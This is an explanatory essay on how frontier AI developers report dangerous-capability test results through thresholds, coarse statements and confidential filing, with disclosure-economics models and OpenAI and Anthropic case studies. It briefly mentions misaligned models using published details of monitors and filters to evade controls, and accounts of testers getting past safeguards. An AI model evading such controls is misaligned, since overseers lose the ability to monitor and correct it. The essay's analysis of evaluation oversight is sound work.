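# Reporting AI risk findings without revealing exact capability levels: thresholds, confidential filing and cryptographic proof

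## Why developers limit what they publish about dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests during development and before release, and several publish results. Governments, researchers and the public use the results to judge how much risk a model adds. Competing developers also read them and learn how good the model is. A developer that wants to report honestly on risk therefore has to decide how much competitive advantage to give up.

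### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

The tests are part of a safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the dangers it looks for and says what it will do once a model is capable enough to pose them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models independently of their developers, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first framework in September of that year.

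At the centre of a framework stands the threshold, a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one works in practice. OpenAI first describes the threshold in words. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. High capability calls for safeguards before release, and a further level, "Critical", calls for them during development as well. Since nobody can measure a sentence, OpenAI then runs automated tests as proxies and sets a cut-off score for each. A score above the cut-off does not settle the matter. An internal advisory group weighs it with other evidence, may ask for laboratory studies or outside experts, and makes a recommendation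 to the company's leadership. (OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so these particulars describe the 2025 version.)

Other developers rely less on numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument about risk instead.

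In a hypothetical case, a developer has an unreleased model that scores 62 on a dangerous-capability test with a scale of 0 to 99. The developer has set its danger threshold at 70. The safety conclusion is that the model is below the threshold, while its exact capability level is the score of 62.

Even that conclusion depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because techniques improve after the test. The invented model scored 62, but with better tools it might score 71, which is above the threshold. The earlier "below the threshold" result would then have reflected the limits of the testers'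 methods.

For this reason a full result is much longer than a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts to draw up a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they published as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, lay out. It asks a developer for the following:

- the threat the test relates to, the result that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question with the model's response
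- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques
- average or best scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs
- a comparison, usually with human performance
- the developer's interpretation, including what would prove it wrong, any notable disagreement over it, and a forecast of near-term performance

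### What a rival learns

The simplest thing a competitor can learn from a disclosure is that a level of capability is reachable. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The notice contained no scores, but competitors still learned that an unreleased model had come close to the top category, that tests from the previous few days had shown this, and that OpenAI had placed its earlier models one level lower. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, which removed a large doubt for any laboratory deciding whether to spend heavily on the same skills.

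An exact score makes it easier for rivals to measure a developer's lead. If a developer reports a score of 62 on a public test, a rival can run its own model, get 51, say, and calculate the gap. A private test gives better protection, since 62 means little to someone who has never seen the questions. But a good report also gives a point of comparison, such as an average score of 58 for human experts, which makes the 62 informative to rivals too. Careful readers also need a forecast of near-term performance to know how soon the model's successor might cross the risk threshold, and that forecast reveals part of the developer's plans.

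Competitors can infer a developer's methods and resources from details about its model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, examined what companies might disclose before they train a model and what their competitors could infer. Competitors could estimate release dates from training dates, and both performance and cost from the amount of computation. Belfield also notes that these items constrain one another because of scaling laws, the fairly regular relations between computation, data and performance, and recommends cross-checking them to find inconsistent reports. A competitor can use the same relations to estimate an item that the developer left out. Hiding the capability score of 62 is therefore less effective if the amount of computation and the training dates are public.

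The competitive argument for secrecy is weaker for a model already on sale. Developers voluntarily publish many capability scores because, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) observes, good scores help sell the product. Rivals can also buy access and run their own tests, though safeguards may hide some of the model's capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that publishing what competitors already know does little or no competitive harm. The case for secrecy is strongest for models that outsiders cannot query, such as unreleased models used inside the company.

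Safety can also suffer when rival developers know little about each other. Anthropic promises that if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Both policies require some knowledge of competitors' models. If every developer hid all its capability levels, Anthropic's promise to delay would rarely take effect.

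### Attackers and embarrassment

Developers have two other motives for keeping results back, and each would justify hiding different things.

One reason is to prevent misuse, since a report can contain material that helps an attacker, such as test questions with correct answers or an account of how testers got past a safeguard. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The score itself is seldom the problem, since a number alone doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Delaying publication may be enough to protect a competitive secret, which loses value as rivals catch up, but a method for defeating a safeguard stays dangerous for as long as it works.

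The other motive is to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and it points to the likelihood of lawsuits from people and firms harmed by those risks. Embarrassment is a very weak reason to withhold a finding from everyone, because safety reporting is supposed to bring out bad news. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) accept a narrow right for developers to redact sensitive information but want outside evaluators to keep editorial control, so that developers cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

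Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. As Belfield quotes them, the commitments allow a company to withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Anthropic also lists public safety and intellectual property as separate grounds for redaction, along with legal duties and privacy, though it does not present the list as complete. Neither the commitments nor Anthropic's list includes avoiding embarrassment.

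Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives apart because an omission looks the same whatever the reason for it. Belfield gives the example of training data. Companies call its contents commercially sensitive, while critics allege that disclosure would expose copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Both may be true of the same dataset. Reputation can also affect what an outside evaluator publishes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged that it needed good working relations with the companies, that it had dropped some unflattering claims which were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot know what the dropped claims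 were.

### Models in use inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) weighs these motives in the most detail. It covers models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core systems. It sorts possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and examines what outsiders would gain and what the developer would risk from each.

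Disclosing capabilities creates the most direct competitive problem. Benchmark scores and the share of computation that goes to internal models would let outsiders see a jump in ability, or a move towards automated AI research, before any product appears. The same facts could expose a developer's research strategy and reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. Charnock and colleagues also worry that rivals who see a large shift of computation towards internal research may feel compelled to speed up their own. By this reasoning, some secrecy about capabilities could serve the public by giving competitors less reason to race.

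Developers have both commercial and reputational reasons to limit what they publish about how models are used. A description of what the models do might reveal proprietary workflows or suggest a new application to a competitor, and it might also show that the models work with little human supervision. Developers withhold details of safety mitigations mainly because attackers could exploit them and misaligned models could use them to evade controls. The authors note that a developer can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without exposing a weakness, but often cannot do the same for specific monitors and filters. With governance, developers mostly want to avoid embarrassment. The authors' best argument for accepting that motive to some extent is that a developer that must publish whatever it finds may stop looking hard at its own practices, and could answer more frankly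 in a confidential review.

Their general remedy is to publish a high-level report, redacted where necessary, and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Information about model families could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. Computation figures could be published in normalised or summary form, or shared only with outsiders under a confidentiality agreement if even a summary would reveal too much or encourage a race. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. One of their four highest-priority disclosures is a broad account of how internal models differ in capability from public ones, which is much closer to reporting "below the threshold" than to reporting an exact score such as "62".

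Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks are manageable, and support this largely with examples of what developers have already disclosed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because companies chose what to disclose, presumably information that did little harm, and what remains secret may do more harm if shared. They also don't estimate how much a competitor would gain.

Developers now share details with trusted parties more often. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessments from within the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect deeper access to catch dangerous capabilities that a shallower test would miss, but they warn that evaluators who work for several developers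 may unintentionally leak know-how from one to another. It also matters who decides what the trusted party sees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks to a framework that offers evaluation results to governments "where appropriate", a phrase that lets the developer decide what to share.

### Four choices and two questions

Most of these remedies change the precision, audience or timing of a disclosure. Replacing an exact result with a less precise true statement is called coarsening. For example, the developer with the 62 can announce "below 70", or "between 60 and 79" to avoid revealing which side of the threshold the model is on. The developer can also give the 62 to a regulator or an evaluator and a summary to the public, or publish the 62 in six months, when rivals may have caught up.

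None of this makes the statement more believable. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report and that a developer could understate its risks. But they argue that the incentive to mislead is weak, because published frameworks and reports leave a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. Such a record works best against precise claims like "our model scored 62", which is false if the logs show 74. A vague claim like "our model poses limited risk" is hard to disprove. The developer therefore has a fourth choice, which is what proof to attach. The options range from its word alone, through an outside reviewer's signature, to cryptographic evidence that the score is below 70.

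Any combination of the four raises the same two questions. The first is what a rival can still learn about the model's capability from the statement, its timing, or its absence. If a developer reports "below 70" for every model and then stops reporting, competitors may infer that a newer model has scored 70 or higher.

The other question is who outside the company can still check the claim, contest it, and penalise the company if it is false. Different bodies often hold these powers. METR could examine internal models and publish its disagreements, but it had no authority to penalise anyone, and the companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice. A regulator may be able to fine a developer but lack the staff to repeat the test. Independent scientists could often find the flaw in an elicitation method if they were shown the method, but a public summary that gives only "below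 70" does not describe it.

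## How much a coarse statement reveals

A rival that knows nothing about the hypothetical developer's model must consider 100 possible scores, from 0 to 99. When the developer announces "below 70", the rival can rule out 30 of them. The announcement's leakage is the amount by which it reduces the rival's uncertainty about the score, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from a message that halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

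### Counting the leakage

If the rival considers all 100 scores equally likely, a statement that leaves n of them possible leaks log₂(100/n) bits. "Below 70" leaves 70 scores and leaks 0.51 bits, while "70 or above" leaves 30 and leaks 1.74 bits. With a threshold this high, a developer reveals over three times as much information by reporting a dangerous model as by reporting a safe one.

A developer that fixes its reporting rule before the test doesn't know which announcement it will have to make, so it needs an average. The chance of "below 70" is 0.7 and the chance of "70 or above" is 0.3, which gives 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. This figure is the entropy of the message. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

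H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy measures how unsure a listener is about which message will come. It equals the average leakage here because the score settles the message. Anyone who knew the score could predict the announcement, so all the uncertainty that the announcement removes was uncertainty about the score. (If the developer added random noise, some of the entropy would be noise and the leakage would be lower.)

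| Reporting rule, fixed in advance | Possible messages | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The same announcement whatever the score | 1 | 0 bits |
| "Below 70" or "70 or above" | 2 | 0.88 bits |
| Five equal bands (0–19, 20–39 and so on) | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Exact score | 100 | 6.64 bits |

Real rivals start with some idea of the score. A rival that has studied the developer's earlier models might already be sure that the score lies between 50 and 79, which leaves 4.91 bits of uncertainty. The threshold rule still leaks about as much as before, 0.92 bits on average, but that is now 19% of the rival's uncertainty instead of 13%.

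### How true statements add up

Suppose the developer whose model scored 62 tells the public that the model is "below 70" and later tells investors that it scored "at least 60". Alone, the first statement leaks 0.51 bits and the second leaks 1.32. Together they leave ten possible scores, 60 to 69, and leak 3.32 bits, well over the sum of the two. Each statement rules out a different end of the scale, and a company lawyer who clears them one at a time will miss their combined effect.

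Enough threshold answers identify the score completely. A rival that could choose the thresholds would halve the range each time:

1. Below 50? No, which leaves 50 to 99.
2. Below 75? Yes, which leaves 50 to 74.
3. Below 63? Yes, which leaves 50 to 62.
4. Below 56? No, which leaves 56 to 62.
5. Below 59? No, which leaves 59 to 62.
6. Below 61? No, which leaves 61 and 62.
7. Below 62? No, so the score is 62.

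Seven answers are enough for any score on this scale, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases. Six can distinguish only 64.

Competitors don't get to question a developer this way, but a developer may answer to several regulators and customers with different thresholds, and it may revise its own threshold while the model stays the same. Each answer about a new cut-off can narrow down the score further. Repeating an old answer reveals nothing more, so a developer that wants to limit leakage should settle on a few cut-offs and use them with every audience.

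### Why bits are an imperfect measure

A statement that leaks more bits can be less useful to a rival, because bits measure only how far the statement narrows the possible scores. Suppose a rival will start a crash programme if the model scored 70 or above, and not otherwise. With the threshold rule, it always decides correctly. With the five bands, which leak far more bits, it decides correctly 90% of the time, because it has to guess when the score is reported as "between 60 and 79". A rival that would act at 40 or above always decides correctly with the bands, but only 70% of the time with the threshold rule.

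In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell developed a way to rank sources of information. In his ordering, reporting rule A is at least as informative as rule B if someone with only A's message could produce B's message from it, using a coin or other random device if necessary. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their beliefs and stakes, can do at least as well with A as with B. The exact score ranks above both coarse rules, since anyone who has it can work out the band and the side of the threshold. The ordering doesn't rank the five bands against the threshold at 70, because the band from 60 to 79 includes scores on both sides of it.

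A developer should therefore consider which decisions its rivals face before it picks a cut-off. If rivals would change their plans at the danger threshold itself, a pass/fail statement gives them exactly the information they need, however few bits it contains. The statement's usefulness to the public also depends on the decision. Knowing that a score is below 70 is enough to decide whether the stronger safeguards are due now, but it is a poor guide to how soon the next model will need them, since the score could be 12 or 69.

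Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider two people who start with different beliefs. Roughly, each expects an experiment that is more informative in Blackwell's sense to bring the other's beliefs, on average, closer to the beliefs they themselves started with. A developer confident in its model's safety should then expect detailed evidence to persuade doubters, and the doubters should expect it to persuade the developer. If the developer still resists giving detail, disagreement about the risk is not enough to explain why. It may fear the commercial cost, or be less confident than it sounds.

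### Silence and unravelling

The calculations so far assume that the developer follows a fixed rule for what it reports. A developer that chooses its wording after seeing the score may reveal much more. A developer that says nothing may also reveal much more.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could hide poor quality by keeping quiet. In his example, the seller offers boxes of apples, and buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller gives no number, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least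 seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides by Smith from Stanford University, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer will estimate everyone else's at 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs too, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the lowest average.

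An audience that cares only about safety prefers a low score. By Grossman's reasoning, it would assume the worst about a freely chosen range, reading "below 70" as 69 and "between 60 and 79" as 79. The developer with the 62 would therefore prefer to say "below 63", which would reveal its score. So the figure of 0.51 bits for "below 70" holds only if the developer fixed the cut-off beforehand.

Grossman's argument needs several premises:

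- Sellers tell the truth, and buyers can check a statement after the sale at no cost, as they can check the weight of a diamond.
- Buyers know that the seller knows the quality.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers agree on what counts as better, and the seller wants only the highest price.
- Buyers work out why a seller would hold something back. They need no experience of the seller, only an understanding of its motives.

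Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. He assumed that the buyer can't ignore a relevant report. Under that assumption, in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the buyer is extremely sceptical and the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom acknowledged that this result assumes a lot, since the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that runs dozens of tests and publishes a two-page summary is in much the same position as that salesman.

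### Which premises hold for AI developers

The premise that buyers can check a seller's claim is weakest for a model that outsiders can't use. They can't verify its score the way a buyer can weigh a diamond. Even an honestly reported score may understate the model's capability if elicitation was weak. Grossman's solution for quality that buyers can't check was a warranty. A car buyer can't inspect the engineering but will notice a breakdown, and a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdowns reveals that the car is poor. Warranties would work poorly for catastrophic risk, because the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

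Audiences also can't always be sure that a developer has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect their firms' future earnings. In the model Smith draws from Dye's work, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

A worked example shows how well silence can protect a developer. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the audience cares about safety and so prefers low scores, and a quarter of developers have no result. Smith's equilibrium condition then implies that developers with results above about 67 stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their models would average 50 if tested, while the other half are hiding scores that average 83. The audience estimates a silent developer's score at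 67, the average for the whole group. This makes a model that scored 80 look safer than it is, but it would make one that scored 62 look more dangerous, so a developer with a 62 discloses it. Silence raises the probability that a model would score 70 or above from 30% to 60%, but doesn't prove that it would. If only one developer in a hundred lacked a result, only scores above 91 would remain hidden. Requiring developers to announce that they have run a test, even without giving the result, would therefore put pressure on the silent ones.

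This premise holds fairly well for flagship models, because many safety frameworks promise tests before release. It fails for internal models that outsiders may not know exist. Silence also reveals less when it is common, as it was among the companies in the 2025 transparency index. But a developer can still show later that it withheld a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors can catch managers who held information back. If managers respond to bad news from elsewhere by revealing that things are not as bad as feared, they must have known earlier. A developer would expose itself in this way if it answered a rival's alarming result with a reassuring one of its own from months before.

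Disclosure also has a cost, and Smith works through a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which that cost is the same for every disclosure. If quality is evenly spread, firms stay silent when their quality is below twice the cost. If publishing a safety result costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points, developers with scores above 60 stay silent. That now includes the hypothetical developer, even though its score of 62 is below the danger threshold. A silent developer still has a 75% chance of being above the threshold.

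The premise of a single audience is the most clearly false. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is bad news about safety, but investors may welcome it as proof of a strong model. Competitors can be discouraged or encouraged. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a working paper in economics, describes a firm that reveals how large its innovation is. Its competitor is discouraged to learn that the firm is efficient, but also encouraged because it can copy part of what it learns. Smith surveys many models of this kind and finds their predictions very sensitive to assumptions about competition, which makes them hard to test.

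*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer that fits the AI case better. Investors pay more for a higher value, but an opponent, such as a competitor, takes an action that harms the firm if it believes the value has reached some trigger. Suppose the trigger is a score of 70, the action lowers the developer's payoff by 60 points, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the developer publishes scores from about 47 to 69 and stays silent about all others. Publishing a score of 80 would leave the developer with only 20 after the opponent's action, while investors value a silent developer at 47. Weak and dangerous models therefore look alike, and about 39% of the models with unpublished scores are at 70 or above.

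If the developer lost 50 points from the action instead of 60, one possible outcome is that it would also publish scores above 80, because the gain from investors' enthusiasm would outweigh the loss. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra is consistent with this, though the company may have had other reasons.

Wagenhofer's model doesn't determine which outcome will occur, because full disclosure is always an equilibrium too. Suijs showed that even a small fixed cost of disclosure rules out full disclosure, but makes complete silence possible for some values of the trigger and the opponent's action. The model also assumes that the opponent responds only to its average estimate, which for a silent developer is 47 and too low to provoke it. A safety regulator that saw a 39% chance of a dangerous AI model would probably not wait for the average to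 reach 70.

The remaining premise is that audiences reason carefully about silence. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. People may also keep quiet about good news. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) consider an audience with some information of its own, and find that the weakest of those with good news have the most incentive to boast. When the standard is easy to meet, boasting can therefore look bad, and strong candidates may say nothing. A developer that doesn't announce passing a lax test has not necessarily failed it. Competitors have the staff and the motive to weigh such possibilities and most of the public does not, so rivals probably learn more from a developer's silence than the people at risk do.

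### The case for coarse results

Coarse results can leave the public better informed than exact ones, because exact results discourage participation. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) model a certifier who measures quality exactly and wants to tell the public as much as possible, but can't force anyone to apply. Applying takes time and effort. A firm of middling quality won't apply if the public will learn that it barely passed, but it may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better firms.

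Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 (best), and applying for a certificate costs a firm the equivalent of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact grades, only firms at 80 or above apply. The rest average 40, so a firm at 80 gains 40 points from its certificate, just enough to cover the cost. If the certifier publishes only passes, with the pass mark at 50, certified firms average 75 and the others 25. The gain is now 50 points, so every firm above the mark applies. The public's average squared error in estimating quality falls from 427 to 208. An "honours" scheme, which gives a simple pass to firms between 40 and 80 and exact grades to those at 80 or above, cuts the error to 107. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme always beats exact grading in their model, and that the best scheme is either pass/fail or honours.

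The result depends on measuring information by squared error, which penalises large mistakes, rather than in bits, which ignore the size of a mistake. With 100 equally likely grades, exact grading in this example conveys an average of 1.59 bits and pass/fail conveys 1 bit, yet pass/fail gives better estimates. A coarse scheme can therefore serve the public's purpose better while revealing fewer bits to rivals.

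Some evidence from environmental labels supports the theory. Among 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only 5 with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels had fine or exact grades. The mandatory sample is small, but the theory predicts this contrast, since a government that can compel disclosure doesn't need coarse grades to encourage participation.

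For AI, the argument is strongest where outside evaluation is voluntary, as in METR's 2026 exercise, because a reluctant developer might stay in if only a coarse result will be made public. This reason for coarseness disappears once a law compels developers to take part. The model also assumes that the certifier measures perfectly, which no evaluator can promise while elicitation is imperfect. It further assumes that applying is equally burdensome for every firm, but a developer with a very capable AI model probably has more to lose from an outside test than one with a weak model.

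Bank regulators face a related choice after a stress test, which estimates whether a bank would survive a severe shock. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study a regulator who knows the results and must decide how much to publish. Banks that don't know which of them will suffer can agree to share the losses, but once everyone knows who is weak, the strong banks have no reason to agree. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect. But if the regulator publishes nothing, investors may distrust every bank and the market may break down. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner found that the regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and part of the results in bad times. The best policy may be a single cut-off or a more complicated rule with several, depending on conditions.

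AI developers don't insure one another as banks do, so the Hirshleifer effect has no direct counterpart in AI. The nearest thing might be an agreement to slow down together. Companies that don't know who is ahead may all see a benefit in it, but a company that has just learned it is far ahead may refuse. The regulator's role carries over less easily. In this theory, the regulator already holds every bank's results and decides what to release. In AI, the developer usually decides, and it has no duty to weigh the public's interest against its own.

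A regulator must also decide whether to reveal the test itself. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) finds that keeping stress-test models secret deters banks from gaming them but can also deter socially useful investment. Secret dangerous-capability tests could create the same trade-off. Developers could not train a model to score low on questions they had never seen, but a developer unsure whether its model would pass might hold back one that was harmless and useful.

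## Pass/fail statements against a threshold

The developer that scored 62 can report "below 70" because the example assumes one score and one threshold. A real developer has to make a series of choices to turn a feared event into a one-line pass/fail statement, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

### From a threat to a verdict

The reasoning behind one such verdict appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model that the company released in February 2026. The model's rating for cyberattacks has six parts:

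1. **Threat.** Attackers use the model to cause severe harm by breaking into computer systems.
2. **Threshold.** A model has High capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
3. **Proxy tests.** OpenAI studied past incidents and concluded that severe harm took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each. They are a set of professional hacking puzzles, an emulated network called Cyber Range, and CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks real flaws in web applications.
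4. **Cut-off.** Each test has a score that counts as a warning, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold.
5. **Safety margin.** OpenAI considers a pass on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It applied the High safeguards to this model anyway.
6. **Judgement.** The company's advisory group and its leadership weigh the results with other evidence.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles, but it rose from 53% to 80% on Cyber Range and from 87% to 90% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is its test of consistency. If OpenAI based that decision on CVE-Bench alone, the cut-off is above 87% and no higher than 90%, and a gain of three percentage points was enough to change the safeguards on a product.

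Safety margins are difficult to set. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, in terms of scaling, between a tested model and the threshold, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The margin still matters a great deal for a model near the threshold. If the developer whose model scored 62 thinks its test might understate capability by 10 points, it should treat 60 as its cut-off, and it can no longer report "below".

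### "Below", "above" and "cannot be ruled out"

OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, where High means matching a capable mid-career research engineer. For cyberattacks, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. Later in the year, OpenAI (2026) stated outright that a model was above a threshold when it rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks.

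"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence more than the model. A developer may say it because good tests came out close to the threshold, or because its tests are too weak to settle the question. The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. The model passed OpenAI's three tests, but it completed none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular had it plan and carry out under realistic constraints. People can easily leave out this uncertainty when they describe the result. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

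Anthropic made the best-known verdict of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included software that blocked a narrow class of information about weapons of mass destruction and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for these protections, but its policy at the time also required them for any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. "Cannot be ruled out" therefore had the same practical consequence as "above", except that Anthropic could withdraw the protections if it later found that the model was below. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how reaching the level differed from being treated as having reached it.

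One of the tests shows why Anthropic was unsure. Participants in a trial had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The Opus 4 result was below the threshold, but its margin of error, from 50% to 76%, included it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42%, with a margin of error extending up to 53%, and Anthropic released it under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

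A precautionary verdict also gives the developer less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to every model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, and it runs the expensive trial only for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. So when it reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used the old Opus 4 figure as the trial result. Readers learned which protections the newer model had, but not how much more it would have helped the participants.

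Developers also word their thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI restated this definition before it released Astra. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as "many", "hardened" or "novel". Google DeepMind, in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, called its thresholds critical capability levels and paired them with alert thresholds on its tests, which were meant to give warning before a model reached a critical level. A developer that announces only that a model has reached an alert threshold is making a "cannot be ruled out" statement.

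Anthropic's policy relies more on argument than on fixed tests, so its verdicts are worded as beliefs. In its February 2026 report, the company said it believed Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research and development in key fields.

### The verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before a new policy took effect, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, did not cross the existing threshold for automated AI research. That threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

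Automated tests were no longer much help in assessing Opus 4.6, which reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On a second suite it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had set 0.6 as the highest score at which Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so the verdict on that test alone would have been "cannot be ruled out".

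Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and scaffolding had a more than 50% chance of making the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Staff said that it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

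METR saw the survey's questions and some other unpublished material. It published two versions of its assessment, one of the risk report as it stood in April 2026 and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The later version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), identifies the choice of answers as the survey's most serious problem. Anthropic was using the answers to support a claim that the risk was very low, but the lowest available option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who ticked that box might all have thought the chance was 1%, or all 49%.

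Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, since an employee may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

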